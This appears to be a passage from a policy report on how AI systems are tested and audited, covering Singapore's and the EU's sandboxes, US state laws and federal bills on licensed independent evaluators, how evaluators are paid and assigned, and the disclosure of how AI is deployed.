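The work took four months, although the sandbox allows up to three for testing. Testers could reach Savos' core feature only by logging in to a session, so the companies had to write special code to run conversations at scale. They also had trouble restarting conversations consistently, because each answer depended on the conversation so far. Impress.ai spent about 100 hours on the project and Asenion about 120.

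The published case study describes the methods, the effort and the lessons, but includes neither scores nor the number of tests Asenion ran. An employer considering Savos can learn that Asenion looked for racial bias, but not whether it found any. Published scores would also have limits, because recruiters can write their own prompts in Talent Lens, and a biased prompt could produce results the tests didn't cover. The main beneficiary was impress.ai, which trained its whole staff in AI risks, began recording risks in its product plans and set up the tests so that it could repeat them.

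### The EU's sandboxes and testing facilities

The European Union's AI Act gives regulatory sandboxes a legal role that Singapore's lacks. A company usually enters a sandbox before putting its system on the market. It agrees on a plan with a national authority, which supervises the work and advises on the law. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. Authorities cannot impose administrative fines under the Act on a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for harm to others.

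As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend that deadline to August 2, 2027, and to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027. If a country opened its sandbox on the new deadline, companies would have only four months to use it before those rules apply.

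The EU also helps pay for Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where developers can try AI and robotics in realistic physical settings. The facilities cover health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. They suit products such as farm robots, whose failures may depend on mud or poor light. Testing there can help a developer prepare for legal checks but does not replace them.

### The cost of testing one application

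Many of the tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work, and most used a few hundred test cases. The hospital's test took about 30 hours. A later test of a job-matching feature at JobStreet, an employment website, took 40 workdays from the testing firm AIDX and four from JobStreet's parent company, SEEK. At eight hours a day, that is about 350 hours in total.

Most of this effort goes into preparation. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* reports that AIDX spent 25 of its 40 days understanding the application's input requirements and building the test datasets. In the pilot, 13 of the 17 participants had serious trouble finding suitable test data. Time was also scarce among the experts needed to decide what a good answer looks like. Alex Leung of the testing firm Vulcan told The Straits Times (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak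 AI systems*, 2026) that many testers may just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreaks, which is cheaper but in his view only a starting point.

Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, another testing firm, complained that the cost and complexity were too much for organizations without large security budgets. The organizers offer free guidance and open-source tools, and in 2025 they were working on a subsidy for part of the testers' fees. Some firms have tested for free, hoping to win customers, but this gives them a reason to please the deployer. Reusable test environments and prompt templates could lower costs further, especially for a company with several similar applications. They would save less of the experts' time, since each new use needs its own definition of a good answer.

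### Carrying a finding to another setting

Singapore's program has tested at least three hiring tools for bias, but their results would be hard to compare even if the companies published them. Testers used impact ratios for Savos and the pilot's interview tool, Mind Interview. For JobStreet, AIDX changed details such as race or gender in synthetic profiles and had a language model judge whether the advice changed. This suits a feature that gives applicants written advice, but an employer could not use the results to rank the three tools. AIDX also did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability, so even a perfect result would not rule it out.

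Results may fail to carry over even when two organizations use the same tool for the same purpose. If wᵢ is the share of cases of type i and fᵢ is the failure rate on that type, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Suppose a tool fails on 1 percent of simple medical reports and 20 percent of complex ones. Its overall failure rate would be 2.9 percent at a hospital where 10 percent of reports are complex, and 10.5 percent at a specialist hospital where half are. If the first hospital published a separate rate for each type, the second could estimate its own overall rate without repeating the whole test. The second hospital would still need to check a sample, because its doctors might use different abbreviations that change the failure rate for each type.

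Singapore AISI recommends breaking down results this way but acknowledges that comparing them across deployments is an unsolved problem. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system.

The organizers' best defense of publishing methods without results is that methods are easier to reuse elsewhere. Another hospital can copy the check on extracted facts even if it never learns Changi's error rate. The sandbox's work also contributed to IMDA's October 2026 guide for testing agents. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the guide tells testers to examine an agent's actions along the way as well as its final result. But a patient or job applicant gains little from a good method if the deployer ignores the test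 results.

### Who volunteers

Participation in all these facilities is voluntary for deployers, so the applications that most need testing may not get it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applications, 200 have a serious flaw. If 10 percent of the sound applications enter a sandbox but only 2 percent of the flawed ones do, the sandbox will test 80 sound applications and four flawed ones. About 5 percent of the tested applications would then be flawed, compared with 20 percent of the whole group. Flawed applications could instead be overrepresented if worried deployers are the most eager for help.

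The pilot's applications look relatively safe. Most served specialists inside an organization, only five were for customers or citizens, and more than two-thirds had a human in the loop. The latest group includes riskier uses, such as ScaleScreen's unsupervised interviews, emotional support for children, and clinical guidance for junior doctors. This weakens the suspicion that only low-risk applications enter, though it does not show how careful their deployers are compared with others.

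The sandbox's entry rules also affect which applications are tested, because each one should add something new to the organizers' knowledge. This suits a program meant to develop testing methods, but a common type of application may affect far more people than a novel one, and its least careful deployer may be one of the later ones.

The organizers want to make testing easier, prepare technical standards and help a market for testing grow. Confidentiality serves those aims because it lets companies look for faults without making them public. The organizers do not claim that their participants are a representative sample. Compulsory entry would bring in reluctant deployers, but it would probably make companies less open with their testers. A less intrusive step would be to compare the sandbox's participants with a register of deployed systems and invite deployers from the missing sectors.

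Even full participation would leave some risks untested. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said in October 2026 that testing individual applications cannot manage every risk, particularly as AI changes cybersecurity. A flaw in one application may matter mainly because it lets an attacker into connected networks, which the application's test may not cover.

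## Licensing, assigning and paying private evaluators

Singapore's sandbox lets companies choose their own testers and keep the results private. Several American states and members of Congress want more formal arrangements built around independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private evaluators that a public body has licensed or designated to check AI systems. An IVO could be a large firm or a single consultant. Supporters hope IVOs can supply expertise governments lack without leaving developers to judge themselves. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that provide for IVOs or require similar outside audits, but none of these provisions had taken effect by early December.

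### From license to withdrawal

Kalkar and colleagues describe how a complete system could work. One of their examples is a tutoring program that an education company has built on another developer's model. Its evaluation would go through seven steps:

1. **Designation.** A designation body checks an evaluator's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and quality control. It then approves the evaluator for a defined kind of work, so an IVO approved for classroom tutors could not automatically test cyber abilities.
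2. **Assignment.** Approved IVOs bid for the job by submitting plans that state the question, the version of the tutor, the people affected, the methods and the evidence they need. A separate administrator picks the winner. The education company can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose its own.
3. **Access.** The IVO asks for upstream information (what the developer knows about how the model was built and tested) and downstream information (what the education company and schools know about how the tutor works in practice). The designation body checks that the requests are proportionate. If a company objects, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitration authority settles any remaining disagreement.
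4. **Testing.** The IVO follows its recorded plan and explains any changes. It keeps the results of planned tests separate from anything it finds by exploring further.
5. **Report.** The company under evaluation and the designation body receive everything. The model's developer learns what concerns its own model but not the education company's secrets. The public gets a short statement of the result, its limits and the evaluation boundary.
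6. **Dispute.** The company can fix a problem and have the IVO retest the tutor, or contest the finding before a panel of other IVOs. Unresolved disagreements stay on the record.
7. **Review and withdrawal.** The designation body rechecks some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion must redo the work at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures stop new assignments and can cost the IVO its license.

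No state has built the whole system, and many of the bodies it needs do not exist. Getting access may be the hardest step, even for a licensed evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to supply complete and credible records on time, which delayed the audits.

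Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO return "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company could not get a passing result by withholding records. However, the IVO would have no power to ban the tutor. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on its findings, and if a school ignored a finding of insufficient evidence, the company would have much less reason to cooperate.

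### What the state laws require

| Law | Main requirement | Who pays the evaluator | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency sets up a system for designating IVOs, but nobody has to hire one | The company under assessment may pay, but not according to the result | In force January 1, 2027; agency's rules due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | The company may pay reasonable compensation | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
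| Connecticut HB 5222 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | The law does not specify | October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year | The developer | Audits from January 1, 2028 |

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on September 9, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. Kalkar and colleagues present 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to be designated. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), 2028 is instead the deadline for the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO, so the first designations could come later.

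According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators dropped the commission. The agency will instead draw on existing standards to set its criteria, and applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard will be relevant evidence but will not decide the case.

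AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. To register, auditors only have to pay a fee and submit information such as their certifications and procedures, so registration does not test their competence. But the law does set standards for their work, such as that they must report what they could not examine, keep their evidence for ten years and refuse to audit anything they helped design. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond.

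The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law is weaker, barring them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor hoping to join a developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply the day after finishing.

Sources cite Connecticut's pilot under two bill numbers, SB 5 and HB 5222. Legislators first put it in section 33 of SB 5, which became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). In an official analysis, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains that HB 5222 repealed that section and replaced it with a similar one. The current version is section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

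Under Connecticut's act, each applicant proposes the harms it will check for, the acceptable level of risk and the way to measure it. The Department of Consumer Protection then decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for the IVO model, and Kalkar and colleagues instead describe the safety standards as set by the state. Having applicants propose the standards lets the state try several approaches before it knows which works best. It could also reward leniency, because a developer can choose whichever approved IVO accepts the most risk.

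The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Companies have a legal reason to take part, because they can offer a verification as evidence if a private party sues them for injury or property damage within the verification's scope. They cannot use it against enforcement by the state. They lose this benefit if they misled the IVO, acted recklessly or ignored a correction it required.

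The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to see whether companies join but is too short to learn much about rare harms.

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires companies to submit to outside scrutiny. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and they consider its annual audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

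The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether it has substantially complied with the plan and with the law's other duties. The auditor could therefore confirm, without testing the model, that the developer ran every test it had promised. Such an audit can expose broken promises, but it provides less evidence about the model than an evaluation would, especially if the developer promised little.

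The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

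Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license that the state could revoke if an IVO's methods became obsolete.

### Proposals in Congress

Both main federal proposals would license evaluators and make evaluation compulsory, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have the Commerce Department's testing center license IVOs to audit the most advanced models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. Under this bill, the Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and its testing center would develop methods and standards.

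Both were still proposals when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list in October. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The June draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed willful misconduct. Without this protection, a wealthy developer could threaten to sue an IVO over an unfavorable finding. But the protection would also cover careless IVOs, so the public would depend on the licensing body to catch bad work.

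A six-month schedule may be too slow for tests of particular models. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so a developer could release three models between assessments. Frequent releases are less of a problem for an annual audit of procedures, like the one in Illinois, because the same procedures may apply to several models.

### Why it matters who picks and pays

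In California and Illinois, a company can pick its evaluator and pay it directly. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and they gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those grades, which the agencies cut sharply when the housing market collapsed.

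Both the way the agencies were paid and their statistical models, which underestimated how many borrowers could default at once, contributed to the failure. Even so, the example shows the risk of relying on licenses alone, because the government had formally designated the agencies.

Choosing an evaluator can produce misleading results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each one has a probability p of wrongly passing a flawed system, and their mistakes are independent. If the company can try up to k evaluators and use the first favorable report, its chance of getting one is

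1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 20 percent, three attempts raise the chance to 49 percent. A company that already knows which evaluators are lenient does not need three attempts.

California and Illinois both forbid payments that depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but the evaluator still knows it could lose next year's contract by writing a strict report. Illinois' publication rule makes it harder to discard an unfavorable report, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the following year.

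### A clearinghouse with an opt-in fee

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. Fees from developers that chose to join would fund the auditors and help new auditing firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job, so auditors would no longer have to please developers to get work.

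Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight themselves. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. They want Congress to preserve a meaningful federal role in overseeing private evaluators.

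The plan is still vulnerable to the political pressure that worries its proponents. An administration could protect a favored developer by pressuring the clearinghouse's leaders instead of the auditors. Private auditors would add some protection, because officials would have to influence an outside firm's report or openly overrule it.

The opt-in fee should make the plan easier to pass and more acceptable to developers. But, as with Singapore's sandbox, the developers that most need an audit may stay out, which could raise the cost for the remaining members. If the clearinghouse had fixed costs of $30 million a year and five developers shared them equally, each would pay $6 million. If two left, the others would each pay $10 million, which might drive out another. Government contracts or insurance that required a clearinghouse audit could give developers a reason to stay.

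### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay for evaluations in advance, on a sliding scale based on the amount and difficulty of the evaluation work they create. Developers of the most advanced models would pay first, and companies that use AI would start paying as the system grew. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should bear the cost because they profit from a risky product and know more about its risks than anyone else.

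A fund administrator would collect the money and assign and pay the IVOs. It would sit within the designation body but have its own governance, in which companies and IVOs would have no role. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would examine its accounts each year. The administrator would pay when an IVO completed agreed stages of work and would not see the findings, which should make it hard to reward favorable ones. IVOs would get no bonus for finding more failures, since a bonus could encourage them to exaggerate.

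The fund would have five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The evaluations themselves, priced by the expertise and monitoring they need |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, work after incidents, and reviews of disputed findings |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for training, tests of evaluators' skill, reusable methods and better access to information |
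| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations |
| Administration and oversight | The registry, assignments, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

The reserve is especially valuable because a second test may embarrass both the company and the first evaluator. Under the proposal, neither could veto spending from it once documented evidence justified a second test. The grants would pay for work that benefits every evaluator but no single client has much reason to finance. Kalkar and colleagues do not propose how to divide the money between the accounts, and a large backlog of ordinary evaluations could leave too little for either the reserve or the grants.

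The clearinghouse would also concentrate more power than the pooled fund, because it would accredit auditors, finance them and assign their work. This would be simple to run, but an auditor that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income. The pooled fund separates deciding who qualifies from deciding who gets each job. This protects IVOs better but requires more institutions, and keeping the administrator inside the designation body leaves the separation incomplete.

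The compulsory fund is the stronger remedy for leniency because developers cannot decline to join. But it needs a law that makes companies pay for evaluators they did not choose, and none of the three states has passed one. The clearinghouse could start with willing developers and test whether neutral assignment works in practice.

### The audit regulator as a precedent

Kalkar and colleagues base much of their design on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It is an independent nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Public companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to support it and can face legal action if they don't. The PCAOB also reviews parts of completed audits, much as the designation body would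 recheck the work of IVOs.

The PCAOB is good evidence that Congress can make an industry pay for the oversight of its auditors without giving the industry control of the money. But it is not a precedent for neutral assignment, the part of the pooled fund that does the most to prevent companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. The PCAOB's fees pay for the regulator, while each public company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

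Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match on this point because it can order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. But it uses this power for particular cases, and sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer. Assigning an evaluator for every routine AI evaluation would be a much larger undertaking.

Unlike AI evaluators, financial auditors also belong to an established profession and check accounts against detailed rules that most companies share. There are thousands of public companies, so the PCAOB can usually offend any one of them without much risk to its income. A fund supported by a handful of large AI developers might lose a fifth of its income if one refused to pay and went to court. This is partly why Kalkar and colleagues want payment in advance and a sufficient reserve.

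### The case for letting companies choose

Letting developers choose their own evaluators has practical advantages, especially before a release. A developer can pick an evaluator that already understands its systems, has passed its security checks and can start at once. An assigned evaluator may need weeks to get to that point, and each new one adds some risk of a leak. If an administrator chose a firm without the right skills, the evaluation would be independent but might miss a serious danger.

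Paying an evaluator also doesn't always corrupt it. California's laws let a company pay its evaluator as long as the evaluator controls its own conclusions. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and one with many clients may lose more from a scandal than it would gain by keeping any single client happy. But reputation is a slow safeguard, because the public may not learn for years that an AI evaluator missed a problem. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its business only after the fraud was discovered.

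Leading developers and the Trump administration have reportedly endorsed this approach in a "voluntary accord". Kalkar and colleagues call the accord self-regulation and fear it will devalue IVOs. Participants can start an accord without waiting for Congress and change its terms as methods improve. Anthropic has already chosen the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded evaluations.

Paying evaluators through a trust could make a voluntary system harder for companies to control. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one early. A similar trust could keep a developer from punishing an evaluator for a particular report, but it could not guarantee money for future work. The Oversight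 Board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

Letting companies choose their evaluators is easiest to defend when speed and secrecy matter most and the evaluator can publish an unfavorable result. It is harder to defend when a pass brings legal protection or satisfies a regulator, because the company then gains more from a lenient evaluator. It might be sensible to let developers choose their evaluators for early tests of an unfinished model, but to assign evaluators neutrally for any finding that has legal effect.

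### Objections to IVOs

Even neutral assignment would not make evaluators fully independent. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Many of them move in the same social circles and have similar ideas about which risks matter. An assigned evaluator with no financial tie to a developer might still overlook the same problems as the developer's staff.

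The industry can also influence the rules. SB 813 requires California's agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but their companies will help write the standards for the organizations that assess them. Competitors may point out when one company is trying to protect itself, though they all benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

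Stricter conflict-of-interest rules can make the shortage of experts worse. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company under evaluation or has a close relative who does. They would also ban IVOs from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. These rules are reasonable, but each excludes some of the few people and firms that already know how to do the work. This makes the fund's training grants more important and is a reason to introduce licensing gradually.

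AB 1405 could increase the number of available evaluators by letting licensed accounting firms follow their own profession's rules in place of some of the law's requirements. Accountants have long experience checking whether a company follows its procedures, so they are better suited to audits like those in Illinois than to finding out how a model behaves. Evaluating the tutor, for example, would also require people who understand teaching, and perhaps pupils with disabilities to try the tutor out.

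There is no standard way yet to prove that an AI evaluator is competent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, where staff analyze samples whose correct results the test organizers already know. Organizers could mix such cases into evaluators' ordinary work so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested. Evaluators could then earn a professional certificate, which they would renew regularly because the technology changes quickly.

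A skilled evaluator can still apply a bad method correctly. Suppose 10 percent of systems have a serious flaw, and a test wrongly fails 5 percent of the sound ones. If the test detects 60 percent of flawed systems, a pass lowers the chance that a system is flawed from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. If it detects 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8.6 percent. The certificate would be the same in both cases, so buyers could not tell how much to trust it unless someone had measured the test's detection rate.

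Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to measure such things before regulators rely on a method. They point to drug regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. Until similar evidence exists for AI evaluations, they would limit firm requirements to what evaluators can already measure reliably, and they would have IVOs disclose when no sound method is available.

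This may leave licensed evaluators with little to verify, but waiting for perfect methods would leave developers to judge themselves, and evaluators need practical work to find out which methods fail. The timing of legal benefits therefore matters. Connecticut will let companies use a verification as evidence in private lawsuits from the start of its pilot, when an IVO may not yet know how many dangerous flaws its tests miss.

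## What deployment disclosure contains and who holds it

However evaluators are appointed and paid, someone has to decide which uses of AI they should examine first. That decision depends on information about how AI is used, and developers, deployers, governments and the people AI affects each hold part of it.

### Upstream and downstream information

Upstream information from the developer is most useful when combined with downstream information from deployers and users. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarizes patient records, and the summaries start leaving out allergies after the developer updates the model. The hospital may notice the omissions without knowing that the model changed, and the developer, who made the change, doesn't know that allergies are missing.

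Someone who has only one kind of information may also blame the wrong company. Raman and colleagues point out that a discriminatory result can come from the original model, a deployer's changes to it, or misuse. Unless outsiders know who supplied what to whom, each company can blame the other and neither has to fix the problem.

An evaluator needs both kinds of information more than once. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on incidents and real-world use.

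### What Raman and colleagues want disclosed

Raman and colleagues ask developers to disclose which deployers they supply and in which domains. They ask the same of services that distribute other companies' models, such as Hugging Face and Together AI.

Such a list would show where many products share one model. Suppose ten employers use screening tools that each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion. If all ten run on one model that misreads certain resumes, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. An evaluator who knew about the shared model could test it first.

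Deployers would disclose three kinds of information:

- **Groups of users.** These data show whether a system works worse for some people than for others.
- **Personalization.** The deployer would explain how much of a person's history the system stores and how it uses that history. This helps an evaluator tell useful personalization from stereotyping, for instance when answers change with the user's name.
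- **Use cases.** The deployer would say what the system is for and whether anyone has modified the original model.

The proposal leaves out training data and fine-tuning methods, because companies often treat these as secrets and researchers do not yet know how to interpret them. It also does not list usage volume as a separate item, although an evaluator needs that figure to estimate exposure. Raman and colleagues wrote the proposal to improve fairness, but an evaluator could use most of the same information to look for other harms, such as medical errors.

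They are wary of making every company publish an inventory like the one US agencies keep, because the agencies have struggled with it. They prefer targeted disclosure, for example in high-risk domains or through voluntary standards.

### The US federal inventory

A 2020 executive order created the federal inventory, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. Agencies must list their AI uses every year, including those in development, being piloted or recently retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so is most basic and applied research.

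OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lists 23 fields that can apply to any AI use. They include the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the vendor, the data behind it and the demographic variables it relies on. Nine more fields, on topics such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals, apply to deployed uses that an agency considers high-impact.

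An evaluator could use the inventory to find health care systems that process personal data, but could not rank them by exposure because no field gives the number of users or decisions. Agencies say whether they tested a high-impact system but not the results, and they name the vendor but not necessarily the model inside the product. They can also report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, as a group. This saves a lot of paperwork but omits details of what may be their most frequent uses.

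Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105 percent, from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70 percent, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it added research and development projects, and the agency said its actual use had not changed much.

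The inventory also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said the bureau had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau said it would add the new uses to the next annual inventory.

Some entries contain little useful information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Auditors have also found gaps in the records behind the entries. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports on an inspector general's review of five high-impact uses at the US tax agency. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no documentation of data quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data, but an outside evaluator would have no record to examine.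 In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that 15 of them add missing information to their inventories and make the data comply with the guidance.

The high-impact label determines whether an agency must fill in the nine extra fields. It applies when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone. Agencies gave the label to about 12 percent of uses and withheld it from another 110 that were of kinds the rules presume to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

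The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, defends the narrower test and thinks agencies have been too cautious about AI in hiring. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) reports that, under OPM's new guidance, resume screening is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. This spares agencies heavy paperwork for minor tools, but the inventory has no field for how often officials open those records.

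Most of the inventory is public and machine-readable. Agencies can withhold information that the law protects, but if only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest of the entry. OMB does not let agencies withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

### The EU database

The European Union's planned database will also cover private companies. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, suppliers of high-risk AI systems will enter information about their products, and public bodies that deploy them will add their own entries. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, suppliers must provide details such as the system's purpose, the data it uses and the countries where they offer it, but they do not have to report the number of users.

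Registration is voluntary for private deployers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. The database could therefore show that a hiring tool is on sale in France without showing which French companies use it. Most entries will be public, but a restricted section will cover law enforcement and migration. Only the authorities will see records of real-world trials, unless the supplier agrees to publish them.

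Companies must register a product that falls in one of the listed areas even if they decide it is not high-risk. The Commission tried to drop this requirement, but Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that it survived in a simplified form. The registrations will show evaluators where companies have exempted themselves.

The database does not exist yet. The Commission has postponed it to the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 but did not delay the separate article on registration. Henning notes that companies may therefore have been required to register since August 2, 2026, without a database to register in. One argument against this reading is that the delayed rules include those that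 determine which systems are high-risk.

Even a finished database may leave out many older products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system sold before the December deadline, for example, could stay outside the law indefinitely.

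### Developers' usage studies

A company that runs a chatbot has a much more detailed source, the conversations themselves. It cannot publish them without exposing its users, so it releases statistics. In Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers describe how they did this with American conversations from January to September 2024:

1. They took about 100,000 conversations at random from Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, after removing identifying information. They took another 100,000 in which the user had rated an answer.
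2. A language model read each conversation and summarized what the user wanted and, separately, what the AI did.
3. A program ranked 332 work activities by how closely they resembled each summary. The activities came from O*NET, a US database of occupations. The language model then decided which of them matched.
4. The researchers divided each conversation equally among its activities, so one that matched three activities added a third of a conversation to each.
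5. They published totals for activities and occupations but kept the conversations private.

Separating the user's goal from the AI's action matters because the two often differ. The researchers found no overlap between the two sets of activities in 40 percent of conversations. For example, a person who asks how to repair a sink is doing a repair, while the AI is teaching.

The automated labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people scored about 0.51 against each other, and the automated labels scored about 0.40 against people. Many of the disagreements arose because the activities have unclear boundaries, so broad categories are safer to rely on than small differences between similar ones.

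Microsoft also estimated how often Copilot completed the user's task. In a check on a different set of conversations, two people judging completion agreed with a kappa of only 0.25. Deployers who see what happens afterward can judge completion better. For example, a hospital can find out whether a summary led to a mistake, which Microsoft cannot learn from the conversation.

Anthropic's index sorts conversations into narrower job tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains that a task must appear at least 100 times before the index counts it, partly to protect privacy. That threshold is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic in the index, which implies a total of around 4 million observations. If 90 of them concerned adjusting insulin doses, the index would show no use for that task.

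The minimum makes it harder to recognize a person from an unusual request, but it also hides rare uses that could do serious harm. A developer could preserve some of this information by grouping rare tasks under a broader category, such as medication advice, or by showing the small counts to an evaluator bound by confidentiality.

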